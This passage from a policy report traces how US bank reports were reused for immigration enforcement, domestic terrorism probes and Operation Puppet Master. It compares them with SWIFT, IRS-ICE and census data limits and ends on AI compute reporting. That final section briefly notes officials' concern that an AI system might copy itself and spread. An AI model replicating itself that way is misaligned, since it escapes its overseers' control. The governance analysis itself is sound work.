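### Every transfer from the Twin Cities

In January 2026, FinCEN issued a geographic targeting order with a different stated purpose for Minnesota's Hennepin and Ramsey counties, which contain Minneapolis and St. Paul. Since February 12, banks and money transmitters there have had to report transfers of $3,000 or more that local customers send abroad. The order exempts listed companies, financial firms and certain other bank customers. FinCEN renewed it in August, and the current version runs until February 6, 2027.

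Firms must report these transfers even if nothing about them is suspicious, according to Faegre Drinker's *FinCEN Narrows Minnesota Geographic Targeting Order*. If a nursing assistant in Minneapolis sends $3,500 to her sister's bank account in Nairobi, her bank must report the transfer by the end of the following month, with the sister's name, address, date of birth, phone number, email address and account number. It must also state whether any of the money came from a government contract or benefit programme. The bank can take the assistant's word for all this unless it has reason to doubt her.

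The Treasury can issue such an order if it has reasonable grounds for concluding that the extra reports are necessary to carry out the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act or prevent evasion of it. Those purposes are so broad that the standard is easy to meet. An order lasts up to 180 days, but the Treasury can renew it.

The stated purpose of FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements on Certain Financial Institutions* (2026) is to combat international money laundering related to benefits fraud in Minnesota. According to the Treasury Department's *Renews Order Requiring Enhanced Reporting When Money is Transferred Outside*, fraudsters took money meant for people who were hungry, disabled or without housing. The department said the fraud may have cost the state billions of dollars and that some of the money had gone overseas. If that is right, tracing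 the transfers is an ordinary use of bank reports. The required data also fit the stated purpose, since the form covers government payments but not immigration status, and the order applies equally to citizens and noncitizens.

The link to immigration enforcement is inferred from the order's timing and location. The order took effect during a large federal immigration operation in Minneapolis. *FinCEN Imposes GTO on Twin Cities, IRS Investigates Local Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that officials described "rampant fraud" in the local Somali community and opened investigations of four local money services businesses at the same time. The newspaper The Republic reported that some Somali leaders had heard of federal agents detaining community members, though they had no details. This doesn't show that immigration agents use the transfer reports, but the order doesn't keep the data from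 them. Firms must keep their records for five years and give them to any "appropriate law enforcement or regulatory agency" that asks, as far as other laws allow.

Failure to comply can lead to fines or prison, and Bloomberg Government's *Bessent's Minnesota Payment Order Sends Banks Racing to Comply* (2026) found some of the largest American banks hurrying to meet the February deadline. American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight* reports that banks in Minneapolis and along the border must either absorb the cost of the extra checks or give up the business. If a bank stops sending money to Kenya or Somalia, its honest customers lose the service too.

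### Executive Order 14406 and eighteen red flags

The next step made immigration status a matter for banks as well as money transfer firms. In Executive Order 14406 of May 19, 2026 (White House, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, 2026), President Trump gave the Treasury 60 days to issue an advisory on people without work authorisation and their employers, and 90 days to propose changes to the rules on customer due diligence. The changes are to ensure that banks can ask about a customer's immigration status and permission to work when relevant to assessing a risk such as fraud or sanctions evasion. The Treasury and bank regulators also had 180 days to consider stricter identification rules that take account of the risks of foreign consular identity cards.

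The order does not require banks to question every customer. Its stated reasons include small cross-border transfers that have paid for terrorism, drugs and human trafficking, and $312 billion that Chinese networks laundered for criminal organisations. Another stated reason is that borrowers who may lose their wages through deportation are less likely to repay their loans. That is true, but the government is creating much of this risk itself. The order addresses the credit risk through lending rules, not bank reports.

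The advisory that FinCEN (2026) issued with three bank regulators on June 5 is stronger on fraud, and describes a common scheme. A builder who wants to avoid payroll taxes and employ people without permission to work writes cheques for "framing" or "drywall" to a shell company set up by a labour broker. The broker cashes the cheques, keeps between four and ten per cent, and pays the workers in cash or through a payment app, in amounts small enough to avoid a report. In one such case, two Honduran nationals and their partners cashed about $89 million in cheques and cost the government more than $38 million. A court sentenced one of the two to 17 years in prison. Financial firms reported over $2.5 billion in suspicious activity of this type in 2025.

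This is tax evasion, one of the main problems Congress had in mind in 1970. FinCEN had already asked banks to report it in August 2023, in a notice whose title mentioned only payroll taxes and workers' compensation in the construction industry. The 2026 advisory builds on that notice but focuses on the workers' immigration status. Nearly all of its eighteen red flags concern farming, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing.

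| Customer | Red flags | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 8 | A Social Security number that doesn't match official records; a construction worker's account, opened with a taxpayer number, that does little except send money abroad |
| Large companies | 5 | Payroll tax deposits too small for the likely workforce; past violations that immigration authorities have publicised |
| Small companies | 5 | Many cheques for under $1,000 to different people who cash them; a new business with hardly any online presence |

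Most of these could help a bank notice payroll fraud. The exception is the construction worker's account, which suggests an immigrant supporting a family and involves no apparent fraud. FinCEN told banks not to treat any single flag as conclusive and asked them to write "FINANCIALINTEGRITY-2026-A002" in reports on the subject.

The most disputed passage concerns the Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the IRS issues to people who have to pay tax but can't get a Social Security number. FinCEN and the regulators encouraged banks to consider whether an ITIN is a risk factor when a customer uses one instead of a Social Security number to open an account or borrow money. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, FinCEN had never specifically encouraged this before. FinCEN's reason is that dishonest labour brokers may use ITINs to open accounts for shell companies. But an ITIN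 is a strange warning sign for tax evasion, since anyone who has one has registered with the tax authority.

Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns* accepts the parts of the advisory about payroll fraud and labour exploitation, but warns that banks may simply conclude that customers with ITINs are dangerous. In the advisory, FinCEN reminded banks that no type of customer carries a uniform level of risk and that the red flags create no new obligations. But the agencies that issued it with FinCEN also examine banks, and a cautious compliance officer may not want to explain to an examiner why the bank ignored their suggestion.

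FinCEN also encouraged firms and the public to use Immigration and Customs Enforcement's (ICE) tip form or phone line to report employers who knowingly hire unauthorised workers. These tips go straight to ICE, so FinCEN's rules on access to its database don't apply. In addition, FinCEN argued that unlawfully earned wages can help finance criminal organisations, several of which the government has designated as terrorists. This argument links the cartel designations to how builders pay drywall workers. The advisory gives much less evidence for this link than for payroll fraud, and neither of its two case studies involves a cartel.

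### A memorandum on political violence

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on September 25, 2025, about two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), begins with that killing and what it describes as a dramatic rise in political violence.

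The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *Turning Counterterrorism Tools Onto Domestic Policy Targets* (2025), quotes the instruction to the Treasury to "identify and disrupt financial networks that fund domestic terrorism and political violence". The Treasury must also give financial firms guidance on filing suspicious activity reports and investigating signs of such funding.

The duty to report suspicious activity already covered every offence, and in the 2020 Act Congress had dropped the word "international" from the terrorism part of the Bank Secrecy Act's purpose clause. The president therefore needed no new power over bank reports and only had to tell officials, in the memorandum, what to look for.

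The government points to real violence. On July 4, 2025, during a protest at an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, someone shot and wounded a police officer. Just Security's *How a Broadly Defined Counterterrorism Statute Could Be Abused* describes the trial of nine people over the protest, on charges that include attempted murder and material support for terrorism. If a group plans an attack like that, investigators should try to find out who paid for its rifles.

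But the memorandum covers much more than shootings. It directs the Attorney General to ensure that domestic terrorism priorities include politically motivated terrorist acts such as assault, rioting, trespass and civil disorder, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, a summary for charitable funders. Federal law defines domestic terrorism more narrowly, as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate the public or coerce the government. A sit-in on private property, for example, is trespass but would rarely fit that definition.

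A bank can't help much with the distinction, because it may see a foundation send $20,000 to a climate group but not whether the group will spend the money on leaflets, bail or something illegal.

### Operation Puppet Master

The most detailed example of how investigators used the memorandum comes from Minneapolis. On January 24, 2026, during the immigration operation there, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, and mass protests followed. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of ICE, then opened what it called Operation Puppet Master. Talking Points Memo's *DHS Spied on Churches, Libraries and Union Halls in Minneapolis Protest Crackdown* describes a defence filing that gives the opening date as January 28, but a separate report by the same outlet puts it in February.

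Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) said it was targeting an organised network of people giving "material support to violent opportunists and agitators" who obstructed, rioted against or assaulted federal officers. Its St. Paul office investigated the "funding sources" of groups it held responsible for organising the protests. One HSI report described the investigation as "involving protest domestic terrorist financing", and Talking Points Memo reported that agents used the presidential memorandum NSPM-7 to justify it.

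In June prosecutors charged fifteen people with conspiring to impede the immigration operation through acts ranging from throwing chunks of ice to setting up blockades. Kevin Riach, one of the defence lawyers, received government documents through discovery, in which prosecutors hand over material to the defence. On August 13 he filed dozens of pages of them to support a motion for more documents.

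ABC News' *Documents show federal surveillance operation in Minnesota targeted progressive groups, unions* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the documents. An HSI slide titled "The Conspiracy" shows eighteen organisations, including a bicycle repair collective and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. Undercover agents attended meetings in churches, schools and parks. On January 31, an undercover agent at a meeting in a Minneapolis library listened to members of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, discuss sit-ins and how to calm confrontations. The agent reported that the group had made clear its focus was peaceful protest.

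The government also obtained several years of certain financial records of the Sunrise Movement, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Communications Workers of America. It sent one summons to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks, and asked Fedwire not to disclose it "for an indefinite period of time". A summons for existing records differs from a bank report or a 314(a) request, so these records alone don't show that agents used the Bank Secrecy Act system.

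### What the emails show

Talking Points Memo described other emails from the same case, in which HSI agents in Los Angeles discuss sending out a 314(a) request and receiving the results. Such a request makes financial firms across the country search their records for named subjects. "Quite a few more responses attached", one agent wrote. A case number in the thread matches that of a search for 29 subjects in a document that FinCEN published.

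The emails show that HSI used a 314(a) request, that firms found matches, and that the Department of Homeland Security treated the messages as relevant enough to hand over in the Minneapolis case. They don't include the search terms, so the 29 subjects could be people, organisations or both. That number matches neither the eighteen organisations on the slide nor the fifteen defendants in the indictment, so it doesn't identify the subjects.

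A former prosecutor, speaking anonymously to Talking Points Memo, went further and said that the government now knows where everybody on the conspiracy chart banks. That may be true, but it assumes that the agents searched for everybody on the chart. Some circumstantial evidence supports a link to the unions. One of the agents in the thread had arrested David Huerta, the SEIU's leader in California, during an immigration raid the previous year, in a case that prosecutors dropped in July 2026. But that arrest could also mean that the Los Angeles agents had their own investigation.

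The certification is not public, so it is also unclear whether the agents certified a money laundering case or a terrorism case. HSI's description of Puppet Master suggests terrorism. If so, the request is among the roughly one in twenty that now concern terrorism. A match is only a lead, and it is not known whether any of these matches led to the union records.

Riach argues that HSI collected the groups' financial records "with zero criminal predicate", meaning without evidence of a crime to justify the inquiry. He has a client to defend, and the government accuses fifteen people of real offences. But the published documents don't explain why a peaceful climate group or a national union would be suspected of financing terrorism, and the agent's own notes on the library meeting count against that suspicion. The department would not comment on its investigations, and the U.S. attorney's office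 in Minneapolis did not respond to reporters.

In 1974 the Supreme Court said it was premature for the ACLU to worry that investigators would use bank records to identify its members and donors, because the government had not asked for any. In Minneapolis the government obtained the records of political groups and unions, and the groups learned of it only because prosecutors brought a case against some protesters. Fedwire transfers are mostly large payments, so they probably reveal little about ordinary members. Still, people may hesitate to donate if they expect an agent to look up the transaction. Ahilan Arulanantham, a law professor at UCLA, told the Associated Press that such investigations could deter people from expressing their beliefs.

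### Complaints from both parties

Republicans had made a similar complaint before Trump returned to office. In December 2024, the House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States*, a report from its Republican majority, repeated the committee's earlier finding that federal law enforcement had used search terms such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP" to target Americans. According to the committee, officials had also treated buying religious texts or firearms as a sign of extremism. Officials still look for extremists in payment records, though the people they scrutinize now have different politics.

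On August 10, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal, both Democrats, and Representatives Warren Davidson and Andy Biggs, both Republicans, asked GAO, Congress's audit office, to review how federal agencies watch Americans' bank accounts. They asked about four practices in their letter (Senator Wyden's office, 2026).

The members asked about subpoenas issued without telling the customer. The Right to Financial Privacy Act generally requires notice, but the Justice Department had told Wyden that it compiled no statistics on whether it gave any. The members also asked about national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand financial records without a judge's approval and which can forbid the bank to reveal the demand. Another question concerned "hotwatch" orders, which require a firm to notify the government of each new transaction on an account. The Justice Department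 gets these from courts under the All Writs Act, an old and very general law, because Congress has never explicitly authorised such monitoring.

The last practice concerns suspicious activity reports. The members wrote that FinCEN and the FBI have "apparently" directed banks to carry out dragnet searches that sweep up customers who have done nothing suspicious. *Congress Wants Answers on Agency Surveillance of Americans' Bank Accounts*, from the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, explains that officials may have informally given banks a list of characteristics, encouraged them to search for customers who fit, and received the results as suspicious activity reports. A 314(a) request, by contrast, must identify particular subjects and go through FinCEN. The members want GAO to determine whether officials used the informal route to avoid those requirements.

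The letter came three days before Riach's filing, so the Minneapolis documents did not prompt it. Its signatories treat section 314(a) as the proper procedure, which officials may be avoiding. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers even that procedure too loose because it lets an agency search nationwide for a person's accounts without a court order or a subpoena.

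## What made reuse easy, and which legal limits on it have held?

Presidents of both parties have found new uses for bank reports, sometimes with a new law but often without one. Possible reasons include the usefulness of the data, the broad purpose clause Congress wrote, the lack of a warrant requirement, the costs falling on banks, the secrecy of the reports, the one-sided penalties, and proposals already drafted when a crisis came. Most of these were present at the same time, so the successful expansions alone can't show which mattered. The failed expansions are more informative, as are three other collections of data that officials wanted: international payment messages, tax returns and census answers.

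### When is a new use "creep"?

Bert-Jaap Koops, a scholar of technology regulation, noticed that writers complained of function creep in hundreds of publications a year, but nobody had written a paper about the concept. His paper *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The new use has to turn the system into a different kind of system, so gradually or quietly that people don't recognise the change as one that needs discussion. Koops argues that this lack of acknowledgement separates creep from innovation.

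By this definition, the 2001 expansion was hardly creep. Congress rewrote the purpose clause publicly and the ACLU objected publicly, though forty-five days left little time for debate. The 2022 alert on Russia fits the definition much better, because FinCEN gave banks a part in export control by reminding them of a duty they already had. The two kinds of expansion need different remedies. Requiring Congress to approve every new purpose would expose quiet changes, but it would have done little in October 2001, when Congress was eager to approve.

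Contrary to Koops, an essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, treats function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems work. It cites the view that the risk exists whenever anyone holds data. If that is right, the only dependable limit is not to collect the data. The history of bank reports supports this pessimism, but the other three collections make it harder to accept completely.

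### Useful data, a broad clause and no judge

Usefulness alone does not explain why officials turned bank reports into a general investigative database. Tax returns, like bank reports, are useful whatever a person is suspected of. They contain an address, an employer and an income, and far more people file them than ever deposit $10,000 in cash. If usefulness were enough, officials would have done the same with tax returns long before.

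The hope that the reports would work was enough for Congress to extend them to terrorism, even though they were poorly suited to finding unknown terrorists.

The purpose clause better explains why reuse was easy. Officials used the reports against drug traffickers, export-control evaders and unauthorised workers without needing the clause amended. Judge and Kashyap regard the Treasury's broad discretion as one of two features of the original Act that still shape the system. This discretion is useful because, for example, it let FinCEN apply existing duties to virtual currencies in 2013 without waiting for Congress to act. However, it also lets the Treasury pick new targets as easily as it keeps up with new methods.

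Where the clause was narrower, it delayed reuse, and intelligence analysts had to wait until 2001 to use the data. Congress can easily amend the clause when it is frightened, but in other years the need for an amendment may be enough to prevent reuse.

The lack of a warrant requirement, which *Shultz* and *Miller* left in place, affects the number of searches more than their purpose. If agents needed a warrant for every search, they could not run tens of millions a year, and a judge might have asked why a peaceful climate group was suspected of anything. But a warrant requires probable cause of a crime, and a drug trafficker's records would have met that test in 1985 as easily as a tax evader's. Warrants would therefore not have limited the system to the problems Congress discussed in 1970.

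### Who pays, and who can complain?

Banks bear most of the cost of the reports. The compliance director of a major international bank told Halliday and colleagues that anti-money-laundering rules cost that bank roughly $2 billion a year. A researcher at an international financial institution guessed that the worldwide total since the late 1980s might approach $1 trillion, though Halliday and colleagues are suspicious of that figure. Customers pay some of the cost without knowing it, and when they have to produce another document for a mortgage, they rarely know which law requires it. Large banks can tolerate the expense as long as their competitors bear it too, and they may even benefit, because compliance is proportionally cheaper for them than for new banks.

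This means FinCEN can add a subject such as chip smuggling without asking Congress for the money to pay for the reporting. Reporting rules fared worse when the costs fell on others. In January 2021, Congress passed a law requiring millions of small companies to tell FinCEN who owned them. Businesses sued in several courts, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies. Small money transmitters near the Mexican border also sued over the lower cash threshold, and some of them won. These cases suggest that a reporting rule's survival depends a good deal on who pays for it, but they are too few to settle the question, particularly as the administration had its own reasons to please small businesses.

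Who can object also matters. Halliday and colleagues point out that the people the system harms, such as migrants sending money home, small charities and wrongly flagged bank customers, are badly placed to organise. Lawyers are much better placed, and the American legal profession has largely kept itself out of the reporting rules, even though the United States pressed other countries to adopt international standards that cover lawyers.

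Secrecy adds to this weakness, because customers can't challenge a suspicious activity report they don't know about. In 2001 Congress strengthened both the secrecy rules and the banks' protection from lawsuits, which Judge and Kashyap think tilted the system against transparency and privacy. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because officials have also reused currency transaction reports, which are much less secret since their threshold is well known.

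The one-sided penalties also encourage banks to drop innocent customers. Around 2012, banks in Britain, the United States and Australia began closing the accounts of firms that sent money to Somalia, because it would have cost too much to work out which ones to trust. Halliday and colleagues cite estimates that Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year and that up to 40% of families in Somalia received some of it.

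These penalties explain why banks respond so readily once the government has picked a new target, even when FinCEN insists that its guidance creates no new duty, as it did about immigrants' taxpayer numbers. They don't explain why the government picks one target over another.

### Waiting for a crisis, and never having to prove it

Crises help explain why Congress granted new surveillance powers. According to Judge and Kashyap, duties that banks had strongly opposed passed with little resistance after September 11. The clearest case is the know-your-customer rule, which regulators had withdrawn in 1999. But once Congress had granted the powers, officials could use them against new targets without a comparable emergency, as they did with the immigration alerts of 2025, which followed an election.

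Judge and Kashyap accurately describe the history as largely, though not entirely, a one-way ratchet. They note that Congress often amends the Act after hearing about a weakness, as it did with split deposits and money transmitters. Nothing comparable draws lawmakers' attention to needless reports, because a report that nobody reads causes no scandal. The reversals, including the 1999 withdrawal, the West Bank alerts and the company-ownership rule, concerned what people had to report. None of them ended any group's access to FinCEN's database.

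Halliday and colleagues ask why the international version of this system survives without proof that it works. They found that the bodies running it checked whether countries had passed the required laws and set up the required agencies, but rarely whether crime fell. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the main finance ministries all have research departments that could have studied whether the system works.

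They think the system has some use, because it makes crime more expensive and produces evidence for prosecutors. But its goals have multiplied. An IMF guidance note mentioned financial stability, the rule of law, corruption, tax evasion, bank fraud and Ponzi schemes, so supporters can always point to a goal that the system might be serving. Its basic idea, that banks should keep out dirty money, also sounds so reasonable that few people ask for evidence. Adding terrorism made politicians even more reluctant to criticise the system, and its value against Iran and North Korea gave the United States another reason to keep it.

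This account mainly concerns international standards, but it fits the American record well. It also suggests that reuse helps the system survive. Each new purpose brings in agencies that would object if Congress cut back the reports, and none of them has to show that the previous purpose succeeded.

### The Treasury and the SWIFT messages

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, which move the money themselves. When a firm in Hamburg pays a supplier in Jakarta, its bank sends a SWIFT message that names both parties, their banks and the amount. In 2001 SWIFT stored copies of its messages in Virginia as well as in the Netherlands, so records of payments that never touched the United States were subject to American law.

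Soon after September 11, the Treasury began demanding these copies with administrative subpoenas, which officials can issue without a judge. The subpoenas covered large blocks of messages, which the Treasury searched for people it suspected of terrorism. SWIFT's customers did not know about the subpoenas or the searches.

The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006, although the government had asked it not to. The newspaper reported that SWIFT's executives had considered pulling out in 2003 and stayed only after American officials agreed to more controls. SWIFT's representatives could sit with the analysts and stop a search, and an outside firm audited the programme. Because SWIFT might have stopped cooperating, it got better terms than any bank customer had, even while the programme was secret.

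Belgium's privacy regulator concluded in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken Belgian law. By the start of 2010, SWIFT had rebuilt its network to keep messages between European banks in European data centres. A US subpoena could no longer reach those messages, so the Treasury needed Europe's consent to obtain them. In February 2010 the European Parliament, which had recently gained a veto over such agreements, rejected the first one because it considered the protection of personal data too weak. A revised agreement took effect on August 1.

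The agreement allows the Treasury to use SWIFT messages only against terrorism and its financing. To get them, the Treasury sends a request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the European Union's police agency. SWIFT can't hand anything over until Europol has confirmed that the request is narrow enough and explains why the data are needed. The messages then go into a separate database. Before searching it for someone, an analyst must record the evidence connecting that person to terrorism. The agreement forbids automated searches for suspicious patterns. Independent overseers, including someone appointed by the European Commission, can follow the searches in real time, ask for more evidence and block any that seem improper. The Treasury must delete messages within five years unless it has extracted them for a case.

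European and American officials review the arrangement jointly every few years. The European Commission was "overall satisfied" in its sixth review, in 2022, after checking a random sample of requests and searches. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission "broadly" satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports that the programme produced more than 58,000 leads between 2019 and 2021, some of them about attacks in Europe.

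The checks have been weaker than the agreement suggests. Europol's data protection supervisors found in March 2011 that the Treasury's written requests were too general to verify, and that Europol had relied partly on oral briefings to approve them. Europol also receives leads from the programme, so it has a reason to keep the data coming. The early review teams used interviews and documents and didn't check the system's logs.

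In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had been accessing SWIFT's network by other means. The European Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the Commission found no breach and kept it in place. The agreement limits what the Treasury does with the messages it receives, but an agency that can take them directly does not need to request them under the agreement.

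Even so, the limit on what the SWIFT messages can be used for seems to have held. The office that issued the subpoenas also runs the sanctions against Iran and North Korea, and the messages would be very useful for enforcing them. The Treasury used bank reports for both counterterrorism and sanctions, but it apparently has not done the same with SWIFT messages, most plausibly because Europe could cut off the supply.

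The next test may be over the meaning of "terrorism". The agreement defines it by conduct, such as violence meant to intimidate a population or coerce a government, and not by American lists. The State Department's designation of a cartel therefore doesn't settle whether analysts may search for its money, though many cartels do use such violence. The 2022 review took place before the designations.

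### Tax returns after Watergate

Before 1976, the president could open tax returns to other departments by executive order. In 1973 President Nixon gave the Agriculture Department access to farmers' returns. In 1972 a White House aide had given the IRS commissioner a list of political opponents to investigate. The commissioner refused, with the support of Treasury Secretary George Shultz.

Congress responded in 1976 by rewriting section 6103 of the tax code. Unlike the Bank Secrecy Act, section 6103 makes secrecy the default. The IRS may not share a return, or information from it, unless a listed exception applies. Congress has added many exceptions since, including some for child support and, from January 2002, terrorism. Purpose expansion happens with tax returns too, but Congress has to write each new purpose into the law, usually with conditions.

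In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE, relying on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The acting head of the IRS resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). Citing government records, the plaintiffs in *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent* (2026) allege that ICE initially asked for the addresses of 7.3 million people.

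The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE then sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned 47,289 addresses, all to a single ICE employee. For 42,695 of them, the IRS had matched only a name and a taxpayer number, without checking the address ICE supplied against IRS records.

That was a serious mistake, because the exception requires the agency to supply the person's name and address, even when it is asking for an address. Bramwell explains that this makes the agency show it is already looking for a particular person, which prevents it from trawling through the records. The IRS procedure checked only that the address field contained five or nine digits, as a US ZIP code does. According to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*,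 the district court pointed out that "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough.

The exception also allows disclosure only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal investigation, who may use the information only for that purpose. The government argued that one employee could be personally engaged in all 47,000 investigations because an investigation could begin with an overview of agency data, but that seems implausible.

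A charity that gives tax advice to people on low incomes, an association of small businesses and two unions brought the case in Washington. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia halted the sharing on November 21, 2025. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that order on September 8, 2026, finding that the procedure probably broke both the address rule and the rule on who may receive the data. A federal court in Massachusetts had meanwhile barred ICE from using the addresses it already had.

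In February 2026, however, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit found that the April 2025 agreement itself was probably lawful. The plaintiffs argued that Congress never intended ICE to use the exception just to collect addresses, let alone on such a scale, but the panel replied that the text contains no such restriction. If ICE supplied a real address for every person and named the investigator on every case, the IRS might have to answer a very large request. But at an October hearing on the Massachusetts order, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading could open almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

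Section 6103 worked here because it sets specific requirements that a judge can check. The court in Washington could see from the form that the address was missing, so it didn't have to decide whether immigration enforcement was a proper purpose in general.

But the law worked slowly. ICE received the data on August 7, 2025, three and a half months before the first order and six months before any court told it not to use them. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Privacy Tip #479* (2026), the Massachusetts judge found that keeping the data on the employee's computer was itself unlawful storage. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported later still, in June 2026. Its findings, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE* (2026), were that the IRS could not match records accurately and consistently, and that ICE had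 not met the required security standards when the agreement was signed. The IRS knew of the open security problems from its own earlier review of ICE, but nobody acted on that review.

Anyone who wilfully discloses tax information can go to prison for up to five years. A contractor who leaked the returns of Donald Trump and other wealthy people to journalists received that sentence in 2024. In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit reminded officials of the penalties and wrote that the IRS was now "on notice twice over", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The risk of prison may worry an individual employee even if it doesn't worry the White House. But an official who followed a procedure that the department's lawyers had approved could still argue that the disclosure was not wilful.

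### The census in wartime

American census law is stricter still. The Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics, and may not give them to the police, the tax authorities or the immigration service. An employee who discloses them risks up to five years in prison.

An earlier version of these rules failed badly in the Second World War. In the spring of 1942, as the army prepared to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, the Census Bureau told it how many lived on each city block. The confidentiality rule did not apply because these counts contained no names, but the army could use them to find people without knowing their names.

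In March 1942 Congress also lifted the rule for individual answers through the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to any agency whose head requested them in writing for use in conducting the war. In August 1943 the Treasury used this provision to request information on people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and within about a week the Bureau had sent it the names and addresses of 79 people. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found this in the archives and published it in 2007.

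Reuse was easy because Congress had made the disclosure it required legal. The penalties for disclosure therefore did not prevent it, and no outsider was in a position to object.

The wartime exception ended in 1947, and census confidentiality has since survived several challenges. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's file copies of its census forms, because the law protected only the Census Bureau's copies. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year. In 2010 the Justice Department told Congress that the USA PATRIOT Act did not override census confidentiality, although much of that Act gave investigators access to records.

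The law still did not restrict the sharing of population counts. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau gave homeland security officials figures on where Arab Americans lived, by city and postcode. The data were already public, and the Bureau broke no law. After an outcry in 2004, it required senior staff approval for such requests.

### What the stronger limits had

| Data | Permitted uses | Who can stop misuse | Result |
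|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reports | Almost any investigation, plus intelligence work and risk assessment | Mainly the Treasury | Repeated reuse |
| SWIFT messages since 2010 | Terrorism and its financing | Europol and the overseers; the EU can end the agreement | Limit has apparently held |
| Tax returns | Tax, plus listed exceptions | Courts, if someone sues | Unlawful sharing in 2025, which courts stopped after 47,289 disclosures |
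| Census answers | Statistics | The Census Bureau and the courts | Congress lifted the limit from 1942 to 1947; no similar transfer is known since |

The limits that held differ mainly in that someone other than the user of the data could stop the flow. Europe had this power over SWIFT messages once they were stored in Europe. American courts had it over tax data, and used it because section 6103 gave them specific conditions to enforce. The Bank Secrecy Act requires that a use be consistent with a very broad purpose, so a judge has little to check even if a customer finds out about the use and gets to court.

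A narrowly worded limit helps only if it restricts the right things. The census rule protected names, but the army needed only counts. Section 6103 is clearer about how an agency may ask for addresses than about how many it may ask for. Audits and penalties are weaker protection on their own. Audits usually happen after the data have been shared, and penalties don't prevent a use that Congress or a department's lawyers have approved. Penalties can also punish leaks that inform the public. In 2021 a FinCEN employee was sentenced to six months in prison for giving suspicious activity reports to BuzzFeed News, and much of what the public knows about how the system works comes from that leak.

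The organization that holds the data may also have reasons to resist its reuse. The Census Bureau needs people to answer its questions, the IRS needs them to file returns, and SWIFT needs banks to trust it. FinCEN has less reason to resist, because its job is to serve investigators and banks must file whether or not their customers trust it. Resistance can collapse under pressure, as it did at the Census Bureau in 1942 and the IRS in 2025, but the need for cooperation gives officials a reason to object before anyone goes to court.

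A legal limit on one database does not protect the same information in another. An ICE agent who wants a man's address from the IRS must already have an address for him, be working on a criminal investigation, and submit a proper written request. But if a bank has filed a report on the man, his address is also in FinCEN's database, where an agent with access can find it by searching his name.

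## What compute reporting has been required or proposed, and for what stated purposes?

Governments have required far less reporting on computing than on banking. The United States came closest to a general system between October 2023 and January 2025, when an order by President Biden required AI developers to report their largest models to the Commerce Department. Officials gave several purposes for the reports and for related checks on cloud customers, including stopping foreign hackers and keeping the defence industry competitive. They also cited the danger that an AI system might copy itself and spread, but never as the main reason.

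### Why watch the hardware?

A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Several rules apply to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Suppose a developer runs 25,000 chips at 40% of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second each. Together the chips perform 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 in ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

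It is hard to do this unnoticed. A handful of companies design suitable chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. The owner also needs a large building, a cooling system and as much electricity as a small town. Most developers can't afford all this, so they rent chips from cloud firms, most of which are American. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that the compute used in training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, which made it impractical for most developers to run their own data centres.

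Compute use is also easy to measure. Cloud firms charge by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into an approximate number of operations. A cloud firm therefore already has the main figure a government would want, just as a bank knows how much cash a customer has deposited.

A full report might list the developer's legal name and owners, the location of the data centre, the number and type of chips, the amount of computation used or planned, the dates, and who holds the finished weights. A cloud firm could supply much of this, but only the developer could add its safety test results.

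Without the test results, such a report shows who can build a powerful model, but not whether the model is dangerous. In this respect, it is more like a currency transaction report than a suspicious activity report.

### Executive Order 13984 and the hackers

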